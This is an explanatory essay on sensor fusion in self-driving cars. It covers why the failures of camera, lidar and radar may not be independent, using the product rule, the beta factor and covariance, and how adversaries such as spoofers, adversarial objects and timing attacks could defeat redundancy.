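# Sensor diversity, independent failure and the cost of attacking machine perception

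## Sensors, fusion and the difference between accident and attack

A self-driving car usually senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers combine these sensors partly because each adds detail the others lack, and partly for safety, because sensors that work on different physical principles should seldom fail for the same reason at the same time. Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane, sixty metres ahead and in plain view. The camera and the lidar should both detect it, and if one misses it, the other still gives the car reason to brake.

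A system has redundancy when more than one component can do the same job, and diversity when those components are deliberately made different so that a single cause will not disable them all. The car in the example has both. Developers of AI models make a similar case for surrounding a model with several imperfect safeguards. But this reasoning was developed for accidents, not for someone who is trying to make the car hit the van. How well redundancy and diversity still protect against that person depends on how the sensors work and how the car combines their measurements.

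### What each sensor measures

A camera collects light through a lens and turns it into a flat colour picture. A neural network then searches the picture for objects and returns a box, a label such as "van" and a confidence score for each one. Lidar and radar don't record colour, so only the camera can tell a red light from a green one. But its picture contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry. The camera also depends on the available light. If the sun is low behind a van, glare can wash out the part of the picture where the van is. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists glare and low sun among the natural conditions that degrade cameras, along with condensation, raindrops on the lens and fog.

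Most lidars fire infrared laser pulses and time the echoes. Light travels about thirty centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 400 nanoseconds after its pulse left came from something sixty metres away, since the light had to go there and back. By sweeping pulses across the scene, the lidar produces a point cloud, a large set of positions in three dimensions, in which the back of the van appears as a flat patch of points. Lidar works in darkness because it supplies its own light, but fog, rain and snow scatter and weaken the pulses, which shortens its range and thins out the point cloud.

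Radar does something similar with radio waves a few millimetres long. A typical car radar sends out a chirp, a signal whose frequency climbs steadily, and compares the echo with the signal it is still transmitting. The difference in frequency gives the distance, and changes from one chirp to the next give the speed. Fog barely affects radar, but radar locates objects only roughly from side to side, so the van may appear as a few strong reflections without an outline. In highly reflective surroundings, the waves can bounce off more than one surface on the way back, and the radar then registers a "ghost" where nothing stands.

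*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to combine cameras, lidar and radar, rates each sensor in different conditions. At night, lidar and radar do well and the camera is middling. In rain, the camera is poor, lidar is middling and radar is good. In fog, the camera and lidar are both poor, and only radar holds up. Camera and lidar work differently, but both need light to cross the air between the car and the van, so a single bank of fog weakens both. Safety engineers call this a common cause. Diversity makes common causes rarer but doesn't eliminate them, even when nobody is attacking the car.

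### From several sensors to one picture

Fusion means combining the sensors' output into one picture of the surroundings, and the main design choice is when to do it. In early fusion, the car merges raw data or features before it has decided what is there. For instance, software may use the known positions of the lidar and camera on the car to project the lidar's points onto the camera image, then run one network on the combination. Or separate networks may first turn each sensor's data into features, which are numerical summaries of edges, surfaces and shapes, and the car then merges those, often on a grid that shows the road from above. Wei and colleagues class this second version as "intermediate" fusion and describe it as the most widely used method today. In late fusion, the car detects objects separately from each sensor's data before combining the results. The camera's network detects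 a van, the lidar's network detects a van-sized box at sixty metres, and a final step checks whether the two overlap closely enough to be the same object.

A car's sensors will eventually disagree, as when the camera data indicate a van and the lidar data indicate an empty road. The fusion rule determines how the car responds. Engineers may write this rule explicitly, or a network may learn it in training, in which case nobody can read it directly. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) warn in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's term for a survey that also classifies) that the rule itself becomes a target, since an attacker who understands it can exploit how the car reconciles conflicting data.

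Some companies process data from different sensors separately for as long as they can. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a product page from a supplier of driving systems, describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything on the road and build a complete model of it. Mobileye contrasts this with complementary sensors, which each cover some elements of the scene and must be combined to give the car a full picture. The company says the separation greatly reduces the driving data it needs to validate the system. That argument depends on the two channels failing independently.

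### Hiding, phantoms and how attackers produce them

A hiding attack makes the car's perception system miss a real object, such as the van. A phantom attack makes it report an object that does not exist, such as a van when the same road is empty. Attackers can also try to make the system mislabel an object or misjudge its position, but hiding and phantom attacks test redundancy most clearly, because each sensor only has to detect whether an object is in the lane.

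*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same type, reports that missed objects typically lead to collisions and invented ones to needless braking. It also stresses that deceiving one sensor is not enough to attack the car. The error has to get through fusion, and then through the software that tracks objects from frame to frame, predicts their movement and plans the car's path. If the van is missing from a single frame, the tracker may fill the gap and the car may still stop.

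Attackers have two broad means of producing such errors. One is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the sensor registers as a real measurement. This is possible because the false signal and the true one travel through the same physical channel, as *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) notes in its account of lidar attacks. Lidar computes distance from the arrival of an infrared pulse, and it can mistake a pulse from another laser for its own. In the scenario that *ATLAS* (2026) describes, an attacker near the car emits laser signals in step with the car's lidar, either adding points where nothing stands, for a phantom attack, or removing points from a real object, for a hiding attack. Standard cybersecurity defences have trouble detecting this because the attacker interferes with the measurement itself and never has to break into a computer. Attackers can also spoof radar with radio waves,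 and they can project light or images to mislead a camera.

The other means is a physical adversarial object, whose shape, texture or material leads the detection software to a wrong conclusion. The lidar and camera may both record the object correctly, while the network that interprets their data still gets it wrong. The object can look harmless to a person. In the running example, someone might fix oddly shaped cargo to the van's roof that lowers the detector's confidence until the car no longer reports a van. A printed patch on the van's rear doors could do the same to camera-based detection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its guide to attacks on machine learning that a physical attack on an object detector has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change, which is a real constraint when the car is closing on the van.

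To spoof a car with several sensors, an attacker will usually need a separate signal for each type of sensor, because a laser pulse timed to fool a lidar does nothing to a radar. If the attacker instead places an object in the scene, every sensor pointed at the scene measures it. One object might therefore mislead several sensors together, if the attacker can find a form that works on all of them.

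### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system, and NIST gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may be able to try inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know the network's architecture but not its learned parameters. Against the car in the example, a white-box attacker could run copies of its detection networks and fusion rule on their own computer and test a thousand shapes of roof cargo before building one. A black-box attacker might have only a car of the same model and an empty road to test it on.

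NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a strong assumption. Researchers make it anyway because it shows how the system performs in the worst case. The assumption also covers the adaptive attacker, who knows or learns the defence and designs the attack against it. For the car, that could be someone who knows that it checks lidar detections against the camera and plans for that check. Researchers test against such attackers because, as NIST recounts, they have repeatedly published defences that held up against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

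The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are ambiguous for attacks on sensors, because an attacker may know the signal that the sensor uses, the software that interprets it, or both. Khan and colleagues conclude from 48 published studies that attacks on lidar and radar mostly rest on white-box assumptions. *ATLAS* describes lidar spoofing that needs no access to the model's parameters, only the lidar's publicly available scan pattern. Both can be right, because knowing the signal is separate from knowing the software. Zhang and colleagues apply the terms to the radar signal: a white-box spoofer knows the radar's waveform, and a black-box spoofer has to estimate it from observation. Calling an attack "black-box" therefore means little unless it is clear whether the attacker lacks knowledge of the signal or the software.

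### Accident and attack

Many of these attacks have accidental counterparts. Possenti and colleagues describe stray points that appear when one car's lidar picks up pulses from another's, an effect that a spoofer would produce deliberately. Radar can also show ghost objects that nobody has faked. Some surfaces absorb so much laser light that they return no echo, so an object with such a surface can be missing from the point cloud even though nobody tried to hide it. The physics of an accident and an attack can therefore be nearly the same, and the difference is whether the conditions arise by chance or someone creates them on purpose.

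Two international standards cover accidental hazards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failing laser. ISO 21448 deals with hazards from systems that perform inadequately though nothing has broken, such as a working lidar in thick fog. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these, and map them onto the two standards. None of their categories covers faults that someone causes on purpose. The faults they do cover occur regardless of the consequences. The sun is low at certain hours whether or not a van has broken down in the road, and engineers can record how often glare occurs, how often lidar returns thin out, and how often both coincide with an obstacle. Given enough driving, those frequencies are a fair guide to future ones.

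Accident rates from ordinary driving stop being a fair guide when an attacker chooses the moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, borrows a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham to explain the difference. Reliable software has to run on "Murphy's computer", where faults are random, while secure software has to run on Satan's, where an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". An attacker who wants a car to hit a van can wait for an evening when low sun has already weakened the camera, so that he only has to defeat the lidar. He can set up on his first attempt a coincidence that test drivers met once in years of driving. He may fail, since attackers also work under physical limits and some will be careless or badly informed, but we cannot estimate how often he will succeed from the record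 of past accidents.

Khan and colleagues find that researchers throughout the literature demonstrate an attack on one sensor and recommend sensor fusion as the remedy, often without testing whether fusion would stop that attack. Only seven of the 48 studies they reviewed examine attacks on fused perception. NIST discusses a similar question for models that combine several types of data, mostly images and text. It reports that some papers find added resilience, while others find the models vulnerable to attacks on all the inputs at once, and it lists the matter as an open challenge.

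One question is whether using different sensors still protects the car when their failures are no longer independent. Because the camera and the lidar work differently, an attacker who wants both to miss the van must still find something that works on both, though past failure rates can no longer be used to estimate how hard that is. The other question is whether it is enough to make an attack take more money, skill or time, or carry a greater risk of being caught. An added sensor might stop nearly everyone who would think of trying the attack, but not the few who are willing to spend the money and time and take the risk.

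## Independent failure as safety engineers define and use it

Two failures are statistically independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. By the product rule, the probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million, so adding a second sensor no better than the first makes the car a thousand times less likely to overlook an obstacle. But if the lidar misses exactly the obstacles that the camera misses, the car overlooks just as many as it did with the camera alone. Each sensor's miss rate is the same in both cases, so engineers can't work out the joint miss rate from the separate rates unless they also know or assume how often the misses coincide.

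The calculation also assumes that the car brakes when either sensor detects something. The car then misses a van only if both sensors fail to detect it, but brakes for a phantom if either sensor reports one. Adding the second sensor therefore makes misses rarer and phantoms more common.

### Mobileye's validation argument

Mobileye uses the product rule to argue that it can show its cars to be safe with a feasible amount of testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a human record of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. To verify a rate of one in a billion hours without further assumptions, Mobileye would have to check the perception system on more than a billion hours of driving, which would mean recording 3.3 million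 cars for a year. Exactly a billion hours without a failure would not be enough, because they prove that a system that fails once in a billion hours on average has at least a 13% chance of producing that record.

Their solution is to build three subsystems on different technologies and treat a situation as dangerous when at least two of them detect a danger. The car then overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and the misses are independent, any given pair misses it with probability at most p², so the car overlooks it with probability at most 3p². The car also reacts to a phantom only if at least two subsystems report it, which adds another 3p² and brings the total to 6p². To keep that total below one in a billion, p only has to be about one in 77,000. This is why Shalev-Shwartz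 and his co-authors say that something like 100,000 examples can replace a billion if each subsystem is tested separately.

They do not assume full independence. Their condition is that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as the product rule predicts:

P(A and B fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

The total then becomes 6cp². If c is 1, the product rule holds as an upper limit. If two equally reliable subsystems always fail together, c is 1/p, which is 77,000 or more at these failure rates. The argument depends on c being small, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail around irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but expect the two to fail differently, with the camera missing objects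 and the lidar registering ghost objects caused by particles in the air. They also expect the car to slow down in such weather, so braking for a ghost object would do little harm.

The point about different mistakes is only partly right, because in fog a lidar also gets fewer points back from the van and may miss it just as the camera does. Slowing down would help with missed objects too, if the car can detect that its sensors are impaired.

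Later versions of the argument have two channels instead of three. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate fleet of development cars for each channel. In it, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asks how likely both are to crash at the same moment. This is unlikely, though a shared cause, such as falling into water, could disable both. On an undated page about its safety methodology, Mobileye calculates the chance that the car overlooks a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' separate chances of overlooking it, and no longer includes the factor c. Mobileye now puts the validation data needed at tens of thousands of hours for a channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a car with early fusion.

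Mobileye has also restated its target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that the car go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and avoid unreasonable risks. The first, statistical requirement relies much less on the product rule. By the 2017 figures, Mobileye could show that a car matches the human fatality rate with somewhat more than a million hours of driving, or 30 million miles. The company could test the complete car over that distance with a large fleet, without assuming anything about how the car's channels fail together.

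### Separate teams, separate mechanisms, independent failures

Engineers call two teams independent when they work without communicating, and two mechanisms independent when they rely on different physics or designs. Neither is the statistical independence that the product rule requires. A company can arrange for separate teams and mechanisms, but someone has to measure the finished system to find out whether its failures are independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that writers on the subject use the word so freely that its meanings get confused.

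In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently. They hoped that programmers who never spoke to each other would make different mistakes, so that a computer could run several versions of a program and outvote the faulty one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, at the universities of Virginia and California, published the best-known experiment in 1986. As Littlewood and colleagues recount it, they collected 27 separately developed versions of one program and ran them all on a million test cases. They compared every answer with that of a further version, which they presumed to be correct, and recorded which versions failed on each case. They found overwhelming evidence that the versions failed together more often than the product rule predicts for independent failures.

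Opponents of software diversity have often cited that result, but Knight and Leveson also calculated how well the versions would have done in groups of three under a majority vote. The 2,925 possible trios were, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version. Reliability varied widely among them, and some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains that the choice of trio matters so much because many versions shared the same faults, so a given input might cause none, one, two or all three of the chosen versions to fail.

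The factor of ten can't be assumed to hold for cars, because experiments with enough versions for statistics have often relied on students and toy programs. Still, in every controlled experiment that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini knew of, diverse systems were more reliable on average than single versions. Keeping teams separate also has drawbacks. Airbus used deliberately different software in the flight controls of its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separation would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is itself a defence against errors in the requirements.

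Separate mechanisms, such as those of a camera and a lidar, give better grounds for expecting different failures, since a worn-out laser does not affect a camera. But Littlewood and his co-authors warn that this argument applies to physical failures, not to design faults in the software that processes the data. If neither of Mobileye's channels had been exposed to an overturned van during development, both might fail to recognise one, however different the physics of their sensors.

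### Common causes and the beta factor

Fog is a common cause outside the car, but there are also common causes inside it. Possenti and colleagues point to calibration faults and to software that freezes or delays sensor data before fusion. If the car's record of where its sensors point is wrong, the camera and the lidar place the same van in different positions, and fusion can't resolve the conflict by giving one sensor more weight. Each sensor still appears to be working normally. Possenti and colleagues also observe that fusion algorithms often rely on an unstated assumption that faults are independent. That assumption works reasonably well when, for instance, low sun blinds the camera and the radar keeps measuring distance, but less well for faults in equipment that the sensors share.

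A traditional way to allow for common causes is the beta factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. If coincidental double failures are rare enough to ignore, the joint failure rate of a pair is beta times the failure rate of one channel. With a miss rate of one in a thousand and a beta of 0.1, both sensors miss 100 obstacles in a million. The second sensor therefore reduces misses by a factor of ten, compared with a thousand if the sensors failed independently. Littlewood reports that engineers had some data, though not much, for hardware betas between 0.07 and 0.4. A second component reduces failures by a factor of about 14 at the low end of that range and 2.5 at the high end.

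He also gives an example of how this affects a design. Suppose a system needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in a thousand. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each may fail only about five times in a thousand, less than a third as often as the product rule would allow.

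The drawback of the beta factor is that it represents all dependence with a single fixed number. Littlewood doubts that the number stays fixed. Engineers improving a component may mostly remove the faults specific to it and leave the shared ones, in which case beta rises as the components improve. He found little hard evidence either way.

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever a safety argument relies on the independence of two elements. Independence matters commercially because the standard lets developers split a strict safety requirement between redundant elements and build each to a less strict level, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Developers have to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, a shared software component or the same manufacturing defect, and for cascading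 failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. They then have to show that they have prevented these failures or limited their effects. The analysis is mainly qualitative, and developers do not have to measure the correlation between two sensors' failures. ISO 26262 does not cover fog, which comes under ISO 21448.

### Why shared difficulty defeats the product rule

Failures can be dependent even without a discrete common cause such as a power cut, simply because some situations are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this in 1985 with a model of software failure, and R. P. Hughes proposed a very similar model for hardware in 1987. Littlewood illustrates Hughes's model with two identical emergency pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well, even though the first failure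 did not affect it.

The mathematics is short. Let s stand for a situation on the road, including the light, the weather and the obstacle. Let a(s) be the probability that the camera misses the obstacle in that situation, and b(s) the probability that the lidar does. Now make a generous assumption: once the situation is fixed, the two misses are independent. This is conditional independence, and it means that the probability of a joint miss in situation s is a(s) × b(s). To get the joint miss rate over all driving, average that product over the situations the car meets, counting each as often as it occurs. With E for such an average, this gives

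P(both miss) = E[a × b]

The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives

P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The first term is the product rule's estimate from the two overall miss rates, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the camera and the lidar tend to do worse than usual in the same situations, and zero if a situation's difficulty for one sensor has no linear relation to its difficulty for the other.

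Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that teams develop separately but under the same conditions, so that a and b are the same function. In their model, a(s) is the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on input s. The covariance is then the variance of a, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Such programs will therefore almost always fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the teams never communicate. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised the model to teams required to use different methods, which gives the equation with the covariance. Littlewood later derived the same equation for two different types of hardware. When a and b differ, the covariance can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than the product rule predicts. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify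 assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

To see how large the correction can be, suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in a thousand overall but 5% in the hardest 1% of encounters, and the same encounters are hard for both. In a million encounters, each sensor then misses 1,000 obstacles, 500 of them in the hardest 1%. The other 500 are spread over the remaining 99%, where each sensor misses about 0.05%.

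| Encounters | Share of all encounters | Each sensor misses | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 1% | 5% | 25 |
| All others | 99% | about 0.05% | about 0.25 |

In the hardest encounters, both sensors miss in 5% of 5% of cases, or 0.25%. A million encounters include 10,000 hard ones, which makes 25 joint misses. The joint rate is therefore about 25 in a million, 25 times what the product rule predicts. One sensor alone would miss 1,000 in a million, so the second sensor is well worth having, but it reduces misses by a factor of about 40, not 1,000 as the product rule implies.

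Almost all the joint misses come from the hard encounters, so an improvement must reduce misses there to lower the joint rate much. If engineers eliminated every miss in the easy encounters, each sensor's overall miss rate would halve, but the joint rate would stay close to 25 in a million. The chance that the lidar has also missed an obstacle, given that the camera has, would double from 2.5% to 5%, as Littlewood feared for the beta factor. If they instead halved the miss rate in the hard encounters, from 5% to 2.5%, the joint rate would fall to about 6.5 in a million.

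The figure of 25 depends on treating the hard encounters as equally hard. Suppose instead that each sensor misses half the obstacles in a tenth of the hard encounters and none in the other nine tenths. Each sensor still misses 5% of obstacles in the hard encounters and one in a thousand overall, but the joint rate rises to about 250 in a million. Or suppose that glare makes the camera miss 10% of obstacles in half the hard encounters, surfaces that absorb laser light make the lidar miss 10% in the other half, and each sensor misses nothing in the half that is hard for the other. The individual miss rates are again unchanged, but the joint rate falls to about 0.25 in a million, which is lower than the product rule predicts.

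Littlewood and colleagues derive a practical rule from this for regulators who only have failure rates for broad classes of situation, such as day and night. The regulator can multiply the two components' failure rates within each class and average the products over the classes, as the table does. Within each class, some situations will usually still be harder than others for both components, so the true joint rate is probably higher. The result is therefore the lowest joint rate a manufacturer may claim, which is 25 in a million if the table is the only evidence. That figure assumes that situations occur as often as in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can change those frequencies by choosing the situation.

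The joint miss rate matters more than independence, and a good sensor that shares some of the camera's weaknesses can easily achieve a lower one than a poor sensor that shares none. A crude sensor that missed 10% of obstacles in every situation would have no covariance with the camera, so the product rule would hold exactly. But the two would still miss 100 obstacles in a million together, four times as many as the dependent pair in the table.

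### Evidence on real correlations

Nobody appears to have published a measured correlation between camera and lidar misses in ordinary driving. One obstacle is that even a very small correlation can be harmful. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent failures. In the table's example it is only about 0.024, which many fields would treat as negligible, yet joint misses are 25 times as frequent as they would be if failures were independent. To measure a correlation that small, researchers would need separate camera and lidar detections for something like a million encounters, along with a reliable record of what was on the road. Mobileye's two channels produce separate detections, which cars with early fusion don't, so its design is well suited to testing the independence assumption behind its argument.

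*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time, and that this significantly increases the frequency of safety violations. A misaligned camera rarely led to a violation, because fusion could correct the error with lidar data, but a misaligned lidar was among the most dangerous faults. Tests like these can establish that a common cause exists and does harm, but they don't measure how often such light occurs on real roads, and nobody can calculate a covariance without that frequency.

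Researchers have measured how strongly the errors of neural networks correlate, though on much simpler tasks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) first estimates how much test data it would take to prove directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver in German traffic. Even on favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual output. Under the paper's formula, two independent subsystems would cut the test data by a factor of nearly 29,000. The paper then tests whether networks trained for the same task fail independently, using standard sets of small images such as handwritten characters. The experiments varied the training data, architecture and starting weights, but even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close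 to 0.60.

That correlation is very high for this purpose. If two sensors each missed one obstacle in a thousand and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, they would jointly miss about 600 in a million, so adding the second sensor would not halve the miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero by rewarding disagreement in training, but the individual networks then performed worse. Using different "sensors", which in this experiment were up to five flat views of a three-dimensional digit, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to achieve the savings in test data. Gottschalk and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and a camera and a radar can probably achieve more, since light and radio waves differ far more than five views of one digit do. The experiment does show that separately trained networks can't be presumed independent.

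Moderate dependence would not ruin Mobileye's calculation. If c is 25, as in the table, each subsystem has to reach a failure rate five times lower than under independence, because the requirement grows only with the square root of c. The 77,000 failure-free hours become about 390,000, still a tiny fraction of a billion. But it is hard to establish that c is no higher than 25, because at the reliability Mobileye was aiming for in 2017, two subsystems would fail together less than once in a billion hours. Checking this directly would take more driving than the argument was meant to save.

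Engineers could estimate c from frequent, less serious errors, such as a van missing from a single frame, but that value may not hold for rare, serious ones. In the table, c rises from 25 to 100 when engineers remove the misses in easy encounters, because nearly all the remaining failures happen where both sensors struggle. A value measured on an early, mediocre system may therefore be too low for the better one that goes on the road.

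## How an attacker changes the calculation

The joint miss rate describes how often a car overlooks an obstacle in ordinary traffic. People who recommend extra sensors as a defence against attackers take it one step further. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. Each sensor rarely misses an obstacle.
2. The sensors work on different physical principles, so they miss obstacles for different reasons.
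3. The sensors therefore seldom miss the same obstacle.
4. An attacker will therefore seldom succeed in making the car miss an obstacle.

Test drives can confirm step 1. Step 2 is largely true of cameras, lidar and radar, apart from common causes of failure such as fog. Step 3 follows as long as not too many situations are hard for more than one sensor. But these steps are about ordinary traffic, while step 4 is about an attacker who chooses what the car will encounter.

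*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identifies the assumption that makes step 4 look plausible. Security researchers commonly suppose that attackers do not, or cannot, attack every sensor at once. If they are right, some fusion algorithm could always rely on the sensor that the attacker left alone. But the car may not use such an algorithm, and it may have no way of determining which sensor is correct. The attacks published before 2021 had each targeted only the camera or only the lidar, but this shows what researchers had tried, not that attacking both at once is impossible.

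Computer security researchers had met the same problem with replicated servers. In *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) discuss services that keep working correctly even if intruders take over some of the servers. They consider it reasonable to assume that accidental failures are independent, but not that a coordinated attack will leave some of the servers uncompromised. If the servers are identical, an attack that works on one works on all. They propose making the servers different, which they say guarantees independent failure. This claim is too strong, because an attacker can find a separate defect in each server and exploit them all at the same time, even if the servers have no defects in common.

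### The average and the worst case

Let a(s) and b(s) again stand for the probabilities that the camera and the lidar miss the obstacle in situation s, and let p(s) be how often that situation occurs. If the two misses are independent once the situation is fixed, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = Σ p(s) × a(s) × b(s)

This is the same average that splits into the product rule's estimate plus a covariance. Weather, traffic and chance determine p(s). An attacker who picks the situation makes p(s) irrelevant, and his chance of success becomes

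max a(s) × b(s), over every situation s that he can produce

The covariance disappears as well, because it describes how difficulty varies across situations and only one situation is left.

In ordinary traffic, about 25 obstacles in a million get past both sensors from the earlier table. An attacker who only waits for a hard encounter, where each sensor misses 5% of obstacles, raises that to 2,500 in a million. If the misses are more concentrated, so that each sensor misses half the obstacles in one encounter out of a thousand, waiting for such an encounter gives the attacker a 25% chance that both sensors miss.

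An attacker can also combine difficulties that rarely coincide by chance. When glare affected only the camera and surfaces that absorb laser light affected only the lidar, in separate encounters, the joint miss rate was about 0.25 in a million. But if an attacker leaves a laser-absorbing obstacle on the road at sunset, each sensor has a 10% chance of missing it, and both miss it 1% of the time. That is 40,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic, with no change in either sensor.

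The attacker can also create situations that never occur in ordinary traffic, such as a van with specially shaped cargo on its roof. Suppose each of two sensors misses this van 90% of the time, and that the misses are independent given the van. Both then miss it in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. The second sensor has reduced the attacker's chance of success only from 90% to 81%, even though the misses are independent. A third sensor with the same weakness would reduce it to 73%, and it would take 44 such sensors to bring it below 1%. Adding an independent sensor therefore helps much less when each sensor is likely to miss than when misses are rare.

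No amount of ordinary driving would reveal this weakness, because the van never appears in it. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, treats attacks on industrial control software similarly. In his model, a successful attack adds failure regions, which are sets of inputs that the software used to handle correctly but now fails on.

Planning for the worst case also changes which improvements are worth making. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) calculates how to divide a budget among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on priority sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites. By the same logic, a car maker might prevent the most accidents by fixing glare, but that does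 nothing to stop an attacker who can use the roof cargo attack if it still works 81% of the time.

### Four ways past several sensors

An attacker can mislead every sensor with one object. Cao and colleagues first looked for something that would affect both camera and lidar. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so the lidar barely registers it. Lasers had worked against lidar, but nobody had studied whether they could also fool camera-based detection. Changing an object's shape affects both sensors, because it moves the points that the lidar records and alters the pixels in the camera's image. Cao and colleagues computed altered shapes for ordinary objects such as traffic cones and report that over 90% of their attacks succeeded, mostly on recorded driving data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, also lists a 2024 study that used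 a single object to target camera, lidar and radar together. Diversity still makes the search harder, since fewer shapes will work on three sensors than on one. But once an attacker has found such a shape, putting it on the road takes no more effort than it would if the car had a single sensor.

An attacker can instead deceive each sensor separately and make the results agree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting infrared light into the camera's view and injecting false points into the lidar's data, positioned so that fusion combines them into one phantom object. The paper simulates this by inserting false data into recorded scenes and leaves a physical test for later. The attack exploits the fact that independent errors rarely coincide. If the camera reports a phantom at a given spot once in a thousand frames, and the lidar independently does the same, both will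 report one there in the same frame only once in a million. Matching detections are therefore good evidence of a real object, unless someone has arranged the match. To do that, the attacker has to deceive both sensors and make the two deceptions line up. If each deception works 90% of the time and they line up half the time, the attack succeeds in about 40% of attempts. Another type of sensor would require another deception and another alignment.

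Even if both sensors work perfectly, an attacker may be able to disrupt the fusion step they share. Fusion depends on knowing where each sensor points and when it took each measurement. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what happens when an attacker disturbs the timing.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* gives an example in which the lidar data arrive five frames late. The system then draws boxes where objects used to be and misses some objects. For a lidar that scans ten times a second, five frames is half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres. The attacker does not have to tamper with the sensors' control units. If he can disrupt fusion with probability f, the car fails with at least that probability, however good its sensors are. *Exploring Adversarial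 Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) reports that errors in matching camera pixels to lidar points also caused problems, contributing to distant phantom objects, which were much harder to correct than missed objects.

The easiest attack may be to deceive one sensor, if the fusion rule gives it so much weight that the others cannot correct it. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked only the camera in systems that combine camera and lidar features inside a neural network. The average detection score of the targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data were untouched. They attribute this to false camera features spreading through the network and contaminating the combined ones. Attacking only the lidar can also work. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites a 2022 lidar attack that defeated all eight perception algorithms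 tested, including some that also used cameras. The product a(s) × b(s) gives the chance that both sensors miss the object, so it does not cover cases where the car overlooks an object that one of its sensors recorded correctly.

### Diversity chosen with attacks in mind

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the mathematics of accidental failure to attacks on computer systems. They distinguish three approaches to diversity by the designers' goals.

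Designers use separation to isolate redundant parts from shared causes of failure, for instance by giving them separate power supplies or development teams. At best, this makes the parts fail independently, but designers should not expect to achieve that because the parts still receive the same inputs. In forced diversity, designers use parts with different designs, such as a camera and a radar, so that influences they can't remove, such as fog, affect each part differently. This can in principle make joint failures rarer than they would be if the parts failed independently. Tailored diversity requires more knowledge, because designers must work out which threats are most likely to defeat each part and choose other parts that are strong against those threats.

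Littlewood and Strigini found that most proposals for diversity in computer security relied on separation or forced diversity, and that none tailored the parts to particular threats. Adding radar to a car because fog weakens both camera and lidar is diversity tailored to weather. Tests in fog can't establish whether the radar would also detect a van that an attacker has disguised from the camera and lidar.

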